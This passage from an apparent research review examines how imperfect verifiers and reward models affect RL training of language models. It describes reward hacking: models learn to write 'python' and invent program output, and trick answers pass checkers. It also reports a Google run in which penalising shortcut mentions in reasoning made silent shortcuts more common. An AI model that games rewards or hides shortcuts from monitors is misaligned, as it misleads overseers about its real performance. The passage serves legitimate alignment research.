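| 50% | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 99% | 10.1 | 9.0 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

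False positives slow learning most on hard problems, where many wrong answers pass along with the few right ones. Near the end of training, when the policy is almost always right, false negatives slow it most. Rad and colleagues found that the share of wrong answers eventually falls as 1/t² over t training steps without false negatives, but only as 1/t with them. With false negatives, reducing that share tenfold therefore takes ten times as many steps instead of about three times as many.

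In this model, mistakes at a constant rate change how fast the policy learns but not its final performance, as long as a + b is below 1. Rad and colleagues tested this by adding artificial noise while training Qwen-2.5-3B, a small open language model, to write Python. Accuracy on new problems rose when 1 − a − b (known in statistics as Youden's index) was positive and fell when it was negative.

### Experiments with random flips

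Two other experiments flipped rewards at random, so a and b were equal. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems and tested it on MATH-500. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP, a collection of short Python problems, and measured the average share of tests its programs passed.

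| Flip rate | 1 − a − b | Best score on MATH-500 | Late score on MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| before training | | 5% | 49% |
| 0 | 1.0 | 75.9% | 89% |
| 20% | 0.6 | similar | within 1 point |
| 30% | 0.4 | similar | about 2 points lower |
| 40% | 0.2 | 72.0% | much lower |
| 50% | 0 | collapse | much lower |

The results broadly agree with the theory, although the programming model lost more at 40 per cent. The small losses are uncertain. At a flip rate of 20 per cent, the 95 per cent interval for Plesner and colleagues' result runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, and they tested on only 90 problems.

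Both experiments flipped the rewards of all answers to a prompt together, which is a mild form of noise. Under GRPO, such a flip reverses the signal from that group of answers, so at a flip rate of p the average signal is 1 − 2p times the correct one. If all the answers in a group are right, their rewards are equal with or without the flip, so the group has no effect on training.

Flipping the reward for each answer separately can create a signal where there should be none. If eight answers are all right and the flip rate is 10 per cent, there is a 57 per cent chance that at least one is marked wrong, and training then pushes the policy away from it. In Plesner and colleagues' runs, separate flips lowered Qwen3 8B's final score to 86.3 per cent, against 88.3 per cent with group flips and 88.4 per cent with none. Only two runs used separate flips, so the size of this difference is uncertain.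 Lv and colleagues had dismissed separate flips as having minimal effect on final performance.

### Improvement without correct marking

A high score after noisy training is weak evidence of tolerance if the model could have reached it without correct marking. In a second experiment, Lv and colleagues replaced the checker with a program that did not test whether the answer was right. It gave 0.025 points for each of 40 phrases typical of careful reasoning, such as "we know that", minus a penalty for repetition. Qwen-2.5-7B still reached 70.2 per cent on MATH-500, only 1.8 points below the result with 40 per cent flips. Its improvement was 92 per cent of that produced by perfect marking. The score later fell because the model kept revisiting its reasoning until it ran out of space to give a final answer.

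Lv and colleagues conclude that Qwen had already learned to reason before this stage and that the reward only brought out that ability. Llama-3.1-8B, which started out weaker at reasoning, tolerated noise poorly.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) recounts that Shao and colleagues' *Spurious Rewards* (2025) found that models such as Qwen2.5-Math can improve substantially even when the rewards are random or incorrect. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) defines several of these rewards. A random reward passes any answer with probability 0.5, so 1 − a − b is 0. An inverted reward passes only wrong answers, so 1 − a − b is −1. By the formula above, the random reward contains no information about which answers are right and the inverted reward is consistently misleading, so any gains must have another source.

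Later papers propose two sources of the gains. *Reasoning or Memorization?* attributes them to contamination, meaning that the test problems were already in the models' training data, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* likewise links them to memorised answers that training brings out. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) examines the training procedure instead, using problems that, according to the paper, are absent from Qwen2.5-Math's training data. GRPO clips its updates, which limits how far one step can change a probability. The paper finds that under random rewards, clipped updates mainly change how varied the model's answers are.

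The two explanations are compatible, and under both the gains depend on what the model could already do, so results from one model family do not reliably predict results from another. The effect is unreliable even within the Qwen family, since Lv and colleagues' training collapsed at a flip rate of 50 per cent.

Other work has found training less tolerant of wrong stored answers. Bridgewater's *Noisy Data Breaks RLVR* disputes an earlier claim that training on "100% incorrect" answers lowers performance by only 5 per cent. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) report in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* that Zhu and Kang (2026) found that performance collapsed completely when the stored answers were random, and that gains shrank when they were wrong answers from another language model. Unlike a random flip, a wrong stored answer causes the right answer to that problem to be marked wrong every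 time, so further training does not average the mistake away.

### Mistakes that follow a pattern

Suppose that one recognisable type of wrong answer always passes. The base policy gives a right answer 30 per cent of the time, an ordinary wrong answer 69 per cent and this trick answer 1 per cent. Apart from the trick, the checker still has a = 0.2 and b = 0.3. Across all the base policy's wrong answers, the false-positive rate rises only from 20 to 21 per cent, and 1 − a − b falls only from 0.50 to 0.49. But right answers pass 70 per cent of the time and the trick answer always passes, so the policy with the highest proxy return gives only the trick answer.

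KL-penalised training with coefficient β gives the following results. The second column is for the same checker without the special treatment of the trick.

| 1/β | Right answers, random mistakes only | Right answers, with the trick | Trick answers | Pass rate, with the trick | Current 1 − a − b, with the trick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 1% | 36% | 0.49 |
| 2 | 54% | 52% | 3% | 49% | 0.45 |
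| 6 | 90% | 76% | 15% | 70% | about 0 |
| 10 | 98% | 59% | 40% | 81% | −0.28 |
| 20 | nearly 100% | 7% | 93% | 98% | −0.30 |

The false-positive rate rises during training because a growing share of the wrong answers use the trick. The true return peaks when 1 − a − b, measured on the current policy's answers, reaches zero. Rad and colleagues' rule therefore still gives the direction of learning at each point in training, but the rates measured before training do not predict the outcome. As with the rare overrated answers discussed under coverage, a tiny average error does not protect the policy.

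If the checker had no false negatives, right answers and the trick would always pass and so receive the same reward. The trick would still have the advantage on any problem the model cannot reliably solve.

Repeating the check reduces random mistakes but not exploitable ones, because an answer that uses the trick passes every check. If the developer checks each answer five times with independent mistakes and takes the majority verdict, a falls from 0.20 to 0.06 and b from 0.30 to 0.16.

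Egashira and colleagues tested such patterns by deliberately corrupting a perfect checker for sums of decimal numbers. They trained OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B-Base with each version:

| Mistake in the checker | Effect on the true reward |
|---|---|
| 20% of wrong answers pass, or 50% of right answers fail, at random | slower rise to a similar level |
| right answers in one common format fail | slower rise to a similar level |
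| wrong answers close to the correct number pass | levels off too low |
| any answer containing "Certainly" passes | levels off too low |
| any answer containing "python" passes | collapses to near zero |

Systematic false negatives did little lasting harm because the models learned to avoid the format that failed. False positives were more dangerous. When near misses counted as correct, almost every wrong answer was passing by about step 50. Nearly all the answers in a group then received the same reward, so training stopped improving the models.

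The two keywords had different effects because models learned different behaviour along with each one. Models that learned to write "Certainly" then did the sum in the usual way and mostly got it right. Models that learned to write "python" wrote something that looked like a program and then made up its output. Egashira and colleagues also found that the initial error rate predicted the outcome poorly. A checker that passed near misses on only one side of the correct number could cause performance to collapse, while one that passed them on both sides, and so made strictly more mistakes, only kept performance mediocre.

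### Persistent mistakes in a real test suite

Egashira and colleagues designed their patterns, and a real checker may not contain any as easy to exploit. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested the original MBPP checker, which has about three tests per problem. A wrong program that passes these tests once will pass them every time. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B for 400 steps on 250 problems, rewarding it with either the original tests or a set of about 105 extra tests per problem. Each version was repeated five times.

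The original tests inflated the reward during training by 8.4 points. Of the 2,821 wrongly rewarded answers, about 48 per cent had real bugs, while the rest reflected quirks of the tests. Yet on new problems the model trained on the original tests was only 0.2 points worse, and the 95 per cent upper limit on the difference was 0.75 points. The false-positive rate didn't rise during training, even when Zhang trained the model for twice as long. Two other small models gave similar results.

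These mistakes were persistent but had little in common. In the largest group of wrongly rewarded answers, all 55 programs were different, and none showed signs of deliberate cheating. A bug that passes the tests for one problem probably won't help with the next, so training had no general habit to reinforce. The word "python", in contrast, earned a reward on every problem. False positives are therefore most dangerous when they share a feature the policy can reproduce on every problem.

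A language model used as a checker may have more such features. Plesner and colleagues had language models predict whether each program would pass its tests, rather than running the tests. Qwen3 8B's best score was 87.1 per cent when trained with a 30-billion-parameter checker, 70.4 per cent with a 4-billion-parameter checker and 90.0 per cent with real tests. They ran each setup only once, and the two checkers differed in both the number and the pattern of their mistakes, so the results don't show which mattered more.

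### A misapplied penalty at Google

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a reward error with a clear pattern. In a Google training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts (ways to earn the reward without doing the task properly) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The safety report, which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, adds that this was a small run and not part of any production model.

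During the run, language about shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent, but solution features associated with shortcuts became 26 per cent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

The penalty made a silent shortcut score higher than an open one, although the silent one is no better and is harder to catch. The odds that a shortcut was silent rose about 4.5-fold. In KL-penalised training, a penalty of about 1.5β on each mention would have the same effect. A penalty that applied to open and silent shortcuts equally often would have left these odds unchanged, however noisy it was.

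After Google stopped applying the penalty to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run, which suggests that the penalty caused the earlier change. Such accidents may not always have this effect. OpenAI made a similar mistake and presented evidence that its models' reasoning remained useful for monitoring. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis.

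### Longer training and stronger models

Longer training should reduce the harm from random flips, which mainly slow learning, but it should increase the harm from exploitable mistakes, because the policy has more time to find them. Suppose one answer in a million uses a trick that always passes. A run of 400 steps with 256 answers per step has about a 10 per cent chance of producing the trick at least once. A run a hundred times as long will almost certainly produce it, and training can then make it more common.

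The experiments that found high tolerance used short problems and models with at most 9 billion parameters, and several runs lasted only a few hundred steps. They are therefore weak evidence about long runs with frontier models. Zhang limits the claim to small models and short runs, and cites studies where exploitation grew during training. In one study of agents on long programming tasks, the gap between passing the checks and being correct widened by 28 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the amount of code.

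A stronger model gains less from a trick because it can pass honestly more often, but it may also produce tricks that a weaker model would never find. None of these experiments separates the two effects.

Developers can look for exploitable mistakes by examining a sample of passing answers during training, but simply counting the wrong ones can mislead them. In the example with the trick, 41 per cent of passing answers are wrong at the start, 25 per cent at 1/β = 2 and 24 per cent at the peak, so the checker appears to become more reliable. Sorting the answers by type gives an earlier warning, because the trick's share of passing answers rises from 3 per cent to 7 and then to 22 over the same period.

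## What accuracy on comparisons says about the resulting policy

Developers can detect a bad reward model by inspecting answers while the policy trains, but by then they have already paid for the training. They therefore try to evaluate reward models beforehand, usually by pairwise accuracy, which is the share of held-out comparisons in which the reward model gives the higher score to the answer that annotators preferred (guessing would score 50 per cent).

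Public benchmarks apply this test to many reward models. *RewardBench* (2024) pairs a better answer with one that is worse for a checkable reason, such as a bug or a false statement. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is harder because most prompts have one right answer and three wrong ones, so guessing scores only 25 per cent. The best reward models reach 94 per cent on *RewardBench* and 84 per cent on *RewardBench 2*.

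### Ten answers and 45 pairs

Suppose a base policy gives ten different answers equally often, with true rewards from 1 to 10. The answers form 45 pairs. One reward model puts the worst answer at the top and ranks the other nine correctly. It gets 9 pairs wrong, so its accuracy is 80 per cent. Another reverses the bottom five answers and ranks the top five correctly. It gets 10 pairs wrong, so its accuracy is 78 per cent. Best-of-n gives these true returns:

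| n | Perfect ranking | Worst answer at the top (80%) | Bottom five reversed (78%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 7.2 | 6.3 | 6.8 |
| 4 | 8.5 | 6.0 | 8.3 |
| 16 | 9.8 | 2.6 | 9.8 |
| no limit | 10 | 1 | 10 |

As optimisation increases, the slightly less accurate reward model soon works as well as a perfect one, while the more accurate one eventually leads to the worst answer. Conversely, a reward model that ranks the best of the ten answers first and reverses the order of the other nine has an accuracy of only 20 per cent, but full optimisation against it finds the best answer.

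Accuracy would be far more informative if the error were independent normal noise. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, worked out the relation for that case. It simplifies to

correlation between proxy and true reward = sin(π · (accuracy − ½))

and the true gain is this fraction of the gain from a perfect reward model. An accuracy of 80 per cent would then secure 81 per cent of the possible gain. In their experiments, however, some reward models of similar accuracy led to steady improvement and others to a decline.

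Two equally accurate reward models can also give different results if their scores are spread differently. In the earlier example using the formula from Yano and colleagues, right answers led by 3 points on average, but wrong ones caught up after about 90 draws. The accuracy there is 91 per cent. If the standard deviation were 1.58 for both kinds of answer, instead of 2 for wrong ones and 1 for right ones, the accuracy would be the same, but the wrong answers would never catch up.

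### Why an accurate reward model can be slow to train on

Accuracy also ignores how far apart the scores are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that this matters for reinforcement learning. The paper defines reward variance as the variance of the reward model's scores over the current policy's answers to a prompt. This variance is low when the policy's likely answers all have nearly the same score.

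The simplest case is a softmax policy with a separate parameter, called a logit, for each answer. Gradient training on the proxy return changes the logit of answer y at the rate

π(y) · (score of y − average score)

For a softmax policy, raising an answer's logit changes the proxy return at a rate equal to the answer's probability times the difference between its score and the average score. This rate is small for unlikely answers and for likely answers that score close to the average. The squares of these rates add up to at most the reward variance, so if the variance is close to zero, small changes to the policy barely affect the proxy return and training hardly changes the policy.

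For language models in general, Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed to raise the average of any reward by a fixed amount, including the true reward, is at least of the order of

(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

Cutting the reward variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises this minimum time tenfold. The proof shows that the higher derivatives of the objective shrink along with the gradient, so the gradient cannot grow quickly. The theorem assumes exact gradients and very small steps. *MMR1* (2025) gives a bound in the other direction, showing that the expected improvement under a basic training method is at least proportional to the reward variance.

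A perfectly accurate reward model can still train a policy slowly. Suppose good, ordinary and nonsensical answers have true rewards of 1, 0 and −1, and the policy gives good and ordinary answers about half the time each and almost never gives nonsense. A reward model that scores these answers 1, 0.98 and −1 ranks every pair correctly. One that scores them 1, 0 and 0.5 wrongly ranks nonsense above ordinary answers, but its gap between good and ordinary answers is 50 times as large, so the policy shifts to good answers 50 times as fast.

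Razin and colleagues' second theorem shows that, for any starting policy π, some perfectly accurate reward model makes a given rise in true return take arbitrarily long. Another reward model, which ranks nearly every pair of answers wrongly, can produce the same rise in a time at most proportional to 1/π(y), where π(y) is the starting probability of some sufficiently good answer y, provided it scores y far above every other answer.

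The best reward model also depends on the policy being trained, so no single ranking of reward models is right for every policy. Suppose two reward models each give a high score to a different good answer and the same low score to all others. Training with either model works well if the policy already gives that model's high-scoring answer fairly often, but is very slow if the policy almost never does.

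Dividing rewards by their standard deviation within each group of answers, as GRPO does, would remove the 50-fold difference in the example, but it also magnifies meaningless differences. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) describes this problem in image generation, where common reward models give nearly equal scores to all images for a prompt. Training then optimises for tiny differences in score, and the scores keep rising while the images get worse.

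### The experiment on reward variance

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, against several reward models, with a stronger reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. They trained five proxies on different mixtures of comparisons between the policy's own answers and comparisons between answers from a public dataset. They also made a copy of the true reward that kept all answers in the same order but reduced the gaps between their scores.

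| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, 100% own answers | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Proxy, 75% | 0.62 | 66% | 73% |
| Proxy, 50% | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
| Proxy, 25% | 0.44 | 62% | 75% |
| Proxy, 0% | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| Compressed true reward | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |

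After one pass over the prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers and −0.51 with accuracy on the dataset's answers. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. The policy improved much more slowly when trained on the compressed copy of the true reward than on the less accurate proxies. For the first couple of passes, training on one proxy raised the true reward more than training on the true reward did. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner when the policy was trained on proxies, and could decline.

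These results are weaker evidence against accuracy than they seem. The five trained proxies rank in the same order by variance and by accuracy on the policy's own answers, so comparing them cannot show which of the two mattered. Only the artificial compressed copy separates the two measures. The experiment is stronger evidence against accuracy on the dataset's answers, which ranks the trained proxies almost in reverse order of variance.

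High variance is not enough either. In another experiment with four public reward models, the one with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest variance for every policy tested. It produced the largest gain in proxy reward, but not in true reward.

Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, add that variance helps only if it separates better answers from worse ones. For example, the request to name a 2019 Wimbledon winner has several equally correct answers. One well-known reward model scored Novak Djokovic −1.3 and Robert Farah −19.3, although both had won titles. A player who had not won scored −18.8, slightly higher than Farah. Under a KL penalty with β = 5, the 18-point gap between Djokovic and Farah would multiply the odds of naming Djokovic rather than Farah by about 37, with no gain in true reward.

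Viswanathan and colleagues therefore group answers with similar scores and give each group a single reward. In tests on instruction following and mathematics, this was never significantly worse than using the raw scores and was often much better.

### Benchmark scores and the policies that follow

Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it. Benchmarks predict its results fairly well. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to choose among 16 answers per prompt on seven tasks, and average performance correlated at 0.87 with RewardBench 2 score. This tests only light optimisation, since best-of-16 moves the policy about 1.8 nats of KL from the original.

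The same team then trained a policy by reinforcement learning with each of 17 reward models. Low benchmark scores roughly predicted poor results, but reward models with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 led to similarly good policies. Some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly helped. They had been built on a different language model from the policy, or trained on different kinds of prompts. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own language model.

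To compare both kinds of optimisation, Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models on data with different shares of flipped labels, then treated each in turn as the true reward and the other nine as proxies. They measured success as the gain in true reward from optimising the proxy, divided by the gain from optimising the true reward. This ratio's correlation with accuracy was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.64 for reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. Random label flips are an unusually simple source of error, so accuracy may predict the ratio less well when reward models differ in more systematic ways.

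Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, reported that moderately accurate reward models produced better policies than the most accurate ones. They trained three small T5 language models to give relevant, factual and complete answers, using reward models saved at different points in training. The most accurate reward models were right 69 to 77 per cent of the time, depending on the task. Chen and colleagues suggest that highly accurate reward models cause overfitting, but they did not test this separately. The reward models used to score the final policies were right only 70 to 78 per cent of the time, so scoring errors may partly explain the result.

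Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, used human judges to compare models trained with nine different reward models. Each reward model scored 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and the team used the scores to build comparisons for DPO training. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous chatbots, then cast 12,190 votes on the trained models' answers. Five of the nine trained models scored above the original model. The other four, including the one trained with the largest reward model (340 billion parameters), were level with it or slightly below.

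Accuracy on human comparisons was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.77, but with only nine reward models the 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. A reward model's accuracy in its weaker categories predicted results slightly better than its average did, perhaps because training can exploit any weak area. RewardBench scores had a negative correlation with the votes, but the team had chosen popular reward models that already did well on RewardBench, so their scores varied little.

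The largest recent test of reinforcement learning gave less favourable results. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four language models with 13 reward models each. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the policy's gain in true reward stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings.

| Study | Optimisation | Reward models | Correlation of accuracy with results |
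|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | best-of-16 | 113 | 0.87 |
| Wen and colleagues | best-of-n | 10 | 0.75 |
| Frick and colleagues | DPO | 9 | 0.77 |
| Wen and colleagues | reinforcement learning | 10 | 0.64 |
| Shang and colleagues | reinforcement learning | 13 | below 0.4, sometimes negative |
| Razin and colleagues | reinforcement learning | 6 | −0.28 |

The studies used different benchmarks and measures of success, so their figures are not comparable, but accuracy predicts the results of best-of-n better than those of reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning depends on the gaps between scores as well as their order, and it can move the policy towards answers unlike any in the benchmark. In *R-Align* (2026), two reward models with comparable benchmark results both produced steadily rising proxy rewards, but the policy trained on one kept improving while the other policy's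 performance collapsed.

### Errors among the highest-scored answers

The example with ten answers suggests that mistakes near the top of the ranking do most of the damage. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, derived how much more they matter under KL-penalised training. They assume that true rewards are spread evenly from 0 to 1 under the base policy, and that the reward model rearranges these values among the answers. If g(u) is the true reward of answers with proxy score u, then

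true return = ∫ g(u) · e^(u/β) du / ∫ e^(u/β) du

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. An error at score u therefore has a weight proportional to e^(u/β). With β = 0.1, an error at a score of 0.9 counts about 3,000 times as much as one at 0.1. The KL divergence depends only on β, which makes it easy to compare reward models at the same KL. The following returns are for two reward models that both rank 75 per cent of pairs correctly:

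| KL (nats) | Perfect ranking | Top half reversed | Bottom half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| 2.0 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| 3.6 | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.99 |

Reversing the top half of the ranking produces the familiar rise and fall in true reward as optimisation increases, while reversing the bottom half soon has no effect. Zhang and colleagues found that ranking only the top 10 per cent correctly is nearly enough at moderate KL. This requires that no bad answer scores in the top 10 per cent, a condition that fails when a reward model greatly overrates a rare answer.

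They tested the idea with rubrics, which are lists of weighted yes-or-no criteria. A language model checks each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share that the answer meets. The team refined the rubrics by asking another model what distinguished two strong answers, then trained Qwen3-8B-Base on the resulting rewards. Win rates are against a stronger version of the same model:

| Rubric | Accuracy on better answers | Accuracy on weaker answers | Win rate, general prompts |
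|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 40.3% | 66.2% | 31.3% |
| Refined with one good pair | 42.2% | 67.9% | 33.5% |
| Refined with one great pair | 45.8% | 66.7% | 36.8% |
| Refined with four great pairs | 49.2% | 68.9% | 38.7% |
| Refined with four great and diverse pairs | 47.9% | 69.8% | 39.7% |

Some accuracies are below 50 per cent because ties count as errors. Using one great pair instead of one good pair lowered accuracy on weaker answers but raised it on better ones, and the policy won more often. In the last row, however, the policy improved even though accuracy on better answers fell slightly. In longer training on health and finance questions, policies trained on the initial rubrics peaked early and then declined rapidly, while those trained on the most refined rubrics held up much longer. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the answers, so the experiment does not show how people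 would have rated the answers.

Wen and colleagues found related evidence by varying which pairs of answers they used to measure accuracy. Accuracy on pairs of top-ranked and middling answers best predicted how well the policy performed after reinforcement learning. For best-of-n, the best predictor was accuracy on pairs of middling and poor answers, probably because best-of-n optimises less strongly.

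### Errors that do little harm

Shang and colleagues used this idea to define "harm-aware" accuracy, which ignores a wrong ranking if the worse answer scores below the policy's current average proxy reward. Such an answer generally loses probability during training, so misranking it usually does little harm. In the example with ten answers, if each score is the answer's place in the reward model's ranking, counting from the bottom, the average is 5.5. The reward model that reverses the bottom five then has a harm-aware accuracy of 100 per cent, while the one that puts the worst answer at the top stays at 80 per cent.

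This measure usually predicted training results better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with them also stayed below 0.4. Giving less weight to answers the policy seldom produces did not consistently help, although the theory implies that errors on such answers have little effect. That result holds only for a limited training time, and the probability it allows for misjudged answers shrinks exponentially as training gets longer, so it guarantees little about a rare, overrated answer in a long run.

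Some errors can speed up learning. Suppose the best answer has a true reward of 1, a mediocre answer 0.8 and all others −1. The policy starts with probabilities of 0.1 per cent for the best answer and 10 per cent for the mediocre one. By the formula for logits, the mediocre answer's logit at first grows 89 times as fast as the best answer's. The policy can then come to give the mediocre answer almost every time and take a very long time to switch to the best one. A reward model that wrongly scores the mediocre answer −1 avoids this delay.

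Shang and colleagues saw a similar effect when they trained a language model to follow two instructions at once. If one instruction was much easier at the start, giving half the reward for each could lead the model to learn only the easier one. Rewarding only answers that followed both sometimes worked better, but in other cases only partial credit worked.

### Accuracy as a screen

Despite these problems, accuracy is useful for rejecting bad reward models. Malik and colleagues call a good benchmark score necessary but not sufficient for strong results from reinforcement learning. Razin and colleagues found that more accurate reward models typically reached a given true reward with less KL divergence. Testing accuracy also takes much less compute than training a policy.

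Razin and colleagues found that reward models with high accuracy on a public dataset but low accuracy on the policy's own answers tended to cause reward hacking. Wen and colleagues found no consistent benefit from testing on the policy's own answers, but their reward models differed only in how many training labels were wrong. Real reward models also differ in the answers they were trained on, so testing on the policy's own prompts and answers is safer.

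Small differences in accuracy should not be used to choose between reward models that pass, because a measured accuracy of 75 per cent on 1,000 pairs has a margin of error of nearly 3 points. It is better to do a short best-of-n run and have people or a reliable checker rate the answers that each reward model scores highest. In the example with ten answers, a single best-of-16 selection using the reward model with 80 per cent accuracy would return the worst answer 81 per cent of the time.

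## Missing objectives and more capable optimisers

Comparisons can only test a reward model on the qualities that annotators notice. If people judge a recommended video by whether they would click on it, a reward model can agree with all their choices and still omit an entire part of the true reward, such as the videos' effect on a community.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses this kind of error. In its model, people care about several features of the world and always prefer more of each. The features compete for limited resources, so beyond some point an agent can increase one only by reducing another. The proxy leaves out at least one feature, and the agent changes the world step by step to increase the proxy.

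Their example is a recommender system with four features: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100, which stands for users' limited attention. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement, because these are easier to measure. Suppose that diversity and well-being are high at the start, no feature can fall below zero, and the agent treats the two features in each pair alike:

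| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy utility | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first the agent gains a lot of revenue and engagement for a small loss of diversity and well-being. This trade-off steadily worsens, and gaining the last 0.14 points of proxy utility lowers true utility by 1.86 points. True utility rises and then falls, much as it does in the polytope account, but here the cause is diminishing returns.

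### When the loss has no limit

The loss in this example stops when diversity and well-being reach zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also worked out when it has no limit. Choose any level of true utility, however low. Optimisation of any proxy that omits a feature eventually pushes true utility below that level if two conditions hold:

- The states that are both feasible and worth at least that much form a closed and bounded set, so that moving far enough in any direction makes the world either impossible or undesirable.
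- At least one omitted feature can fall far enough.

The proof starts from the state with the highest proxy utility in that set. From there, the agent can still reduce the omitted feature slightly and spend the freed resources on a feature in the proxy. This raises proxy utility above the set's maximum, so an agent that keeps increasing the proxy must eventually leave the set.

A case with two features shows why diminishing returns matter. Suppose the features add up to at most 0, a feature at level x is worth 1 − e^(−x), and the proxy counts only the first feature. Moving one unit of resources from the second feature to the first lowers true utility from 0 to −1.1, and moving five units lowers it to −146. But if each unit of the first feature were always worth 2 and each unit of the second always worth 1, the agent could move resources forever and true utility would keep rising. The first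 condition then fails, because good states exist arbitrarily far from the start.

The second condition is harder to accept for real features. A reviewer for NeurIPS (2020), which published the paper, summarised the theorem roughly as saying that an optimal agent does arbitrarily badly if an arbitrarily bad region exists. This summary leaves out the competition for resources, but the reviewer is right that the result depends heavily on the lack of a floor. The conference's meta-review (2020) also recorded doubts about whether the results apply to current systems.

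When features have a minimum value, a weaker result still holds. If the world settles into a final state, every omitted feature ends at its minimum. The damage depends on how bad that minimum is. In the recommender example, true utility ends at 14.1, not far below the initial 16, but if the omitted feature were breathable air, the minimum would be fatal.

### Protecting the omitted features

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. One is an agent that holds every unmentioned feature constant. Any improvement in a suitable proxy is then a real improvement, but there may be little room for one. With diversity and well-being fixed at 7, the recommender has no resources left to improve revenue or engagement. The agent would also have to preserve a large and unknown list of features, which they concede is difficult.

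The other remedy is to let people change the proxy, or switch the agent off, at regular intervals. This doesn't help with the worst possible agent, which might destroy much of an omitted feature for a tiny gain in the proxy, so the only safe choice is to switch that agent off immediately. The paper therefore assumes an efficient agent, which never gives up more of an omitted feature than it needs to.

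Designers should then choose the features with the highest sensitivity, meaning the gain in true utility per unit of resources. In the recommender example, a feature at level x has a sensitivity of 1/(2x). Sensitivity starts at 0.5 for revenue and engagement but only 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so the original proxy is the right one. It remains right until all four features reach 5. A designer who stops there reaches the best possible state, even though the proxy omits two of the four features.

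In general, if the proxy can include k features, short steps of this kind are certain to improve true utility until the k + 1 most sensitive features are equally sensitive. Combining the two remedies works even better. When utility is concave and the resource constraint is convex, the process converges to the best possible state if the proxy always names the most and least sensitive features and the agent holds the rest constant. But the designer has to know the current sensitivities of all the features, including those that are hard to measure, and the agent must not interfere with the updates.

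### Proxies that mention every feature

A proxy can also fail without omitting any features. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) reports an objection by Neth that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model covers only proxies that drop features, not those that respond to every feature but in too simple a way. The paper gives a condition under which the second kind can also be catastrophic, meaning that any optimiser brings expected true utility down to its lowest possible value as the optimiser's power grows.

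In the simplest of their models, the world has finitely many states, values run from 0 to 1, and developers limit only the share of states on which the proxy and the true values differ. If every state's true value is below 1, a single disagreement can give the worst state the highest proxy value. Their example is a railway junction with two switches and so four states. The true values are 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and, for the state in which two trains crash, 0. A proxy that gives the crash 1.0 and is right about the other three leads every sufficiently powerful optimiser to the crash. With 20 switches there are about a million states, so a proxy with the same mistake is wrong about fewer than one state in a million.

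Perfect states provide some protection, because a catastrophic proxy must also underrate all of them. If 1,000 of a million states are worth 1, such a proxy must be wrong about at least 1,001 states, or about 0.1 per cent. These theorems show that a proxy with a low error rate can be catastrophic, but not that training is likely to produce one.

### Larger policies and sudden failures

A more powerful optimiser can reach states that a weaker one cannot, so a flaw in the proxy may do no harm until capability increases. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested this in four simulated tasks: controlling self-driving cars in traffic, setting restrictions during an epidemic, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing the video game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed proxies and increased the policy's parameter count by a factor of 100 to 10,000,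 depending on the task.

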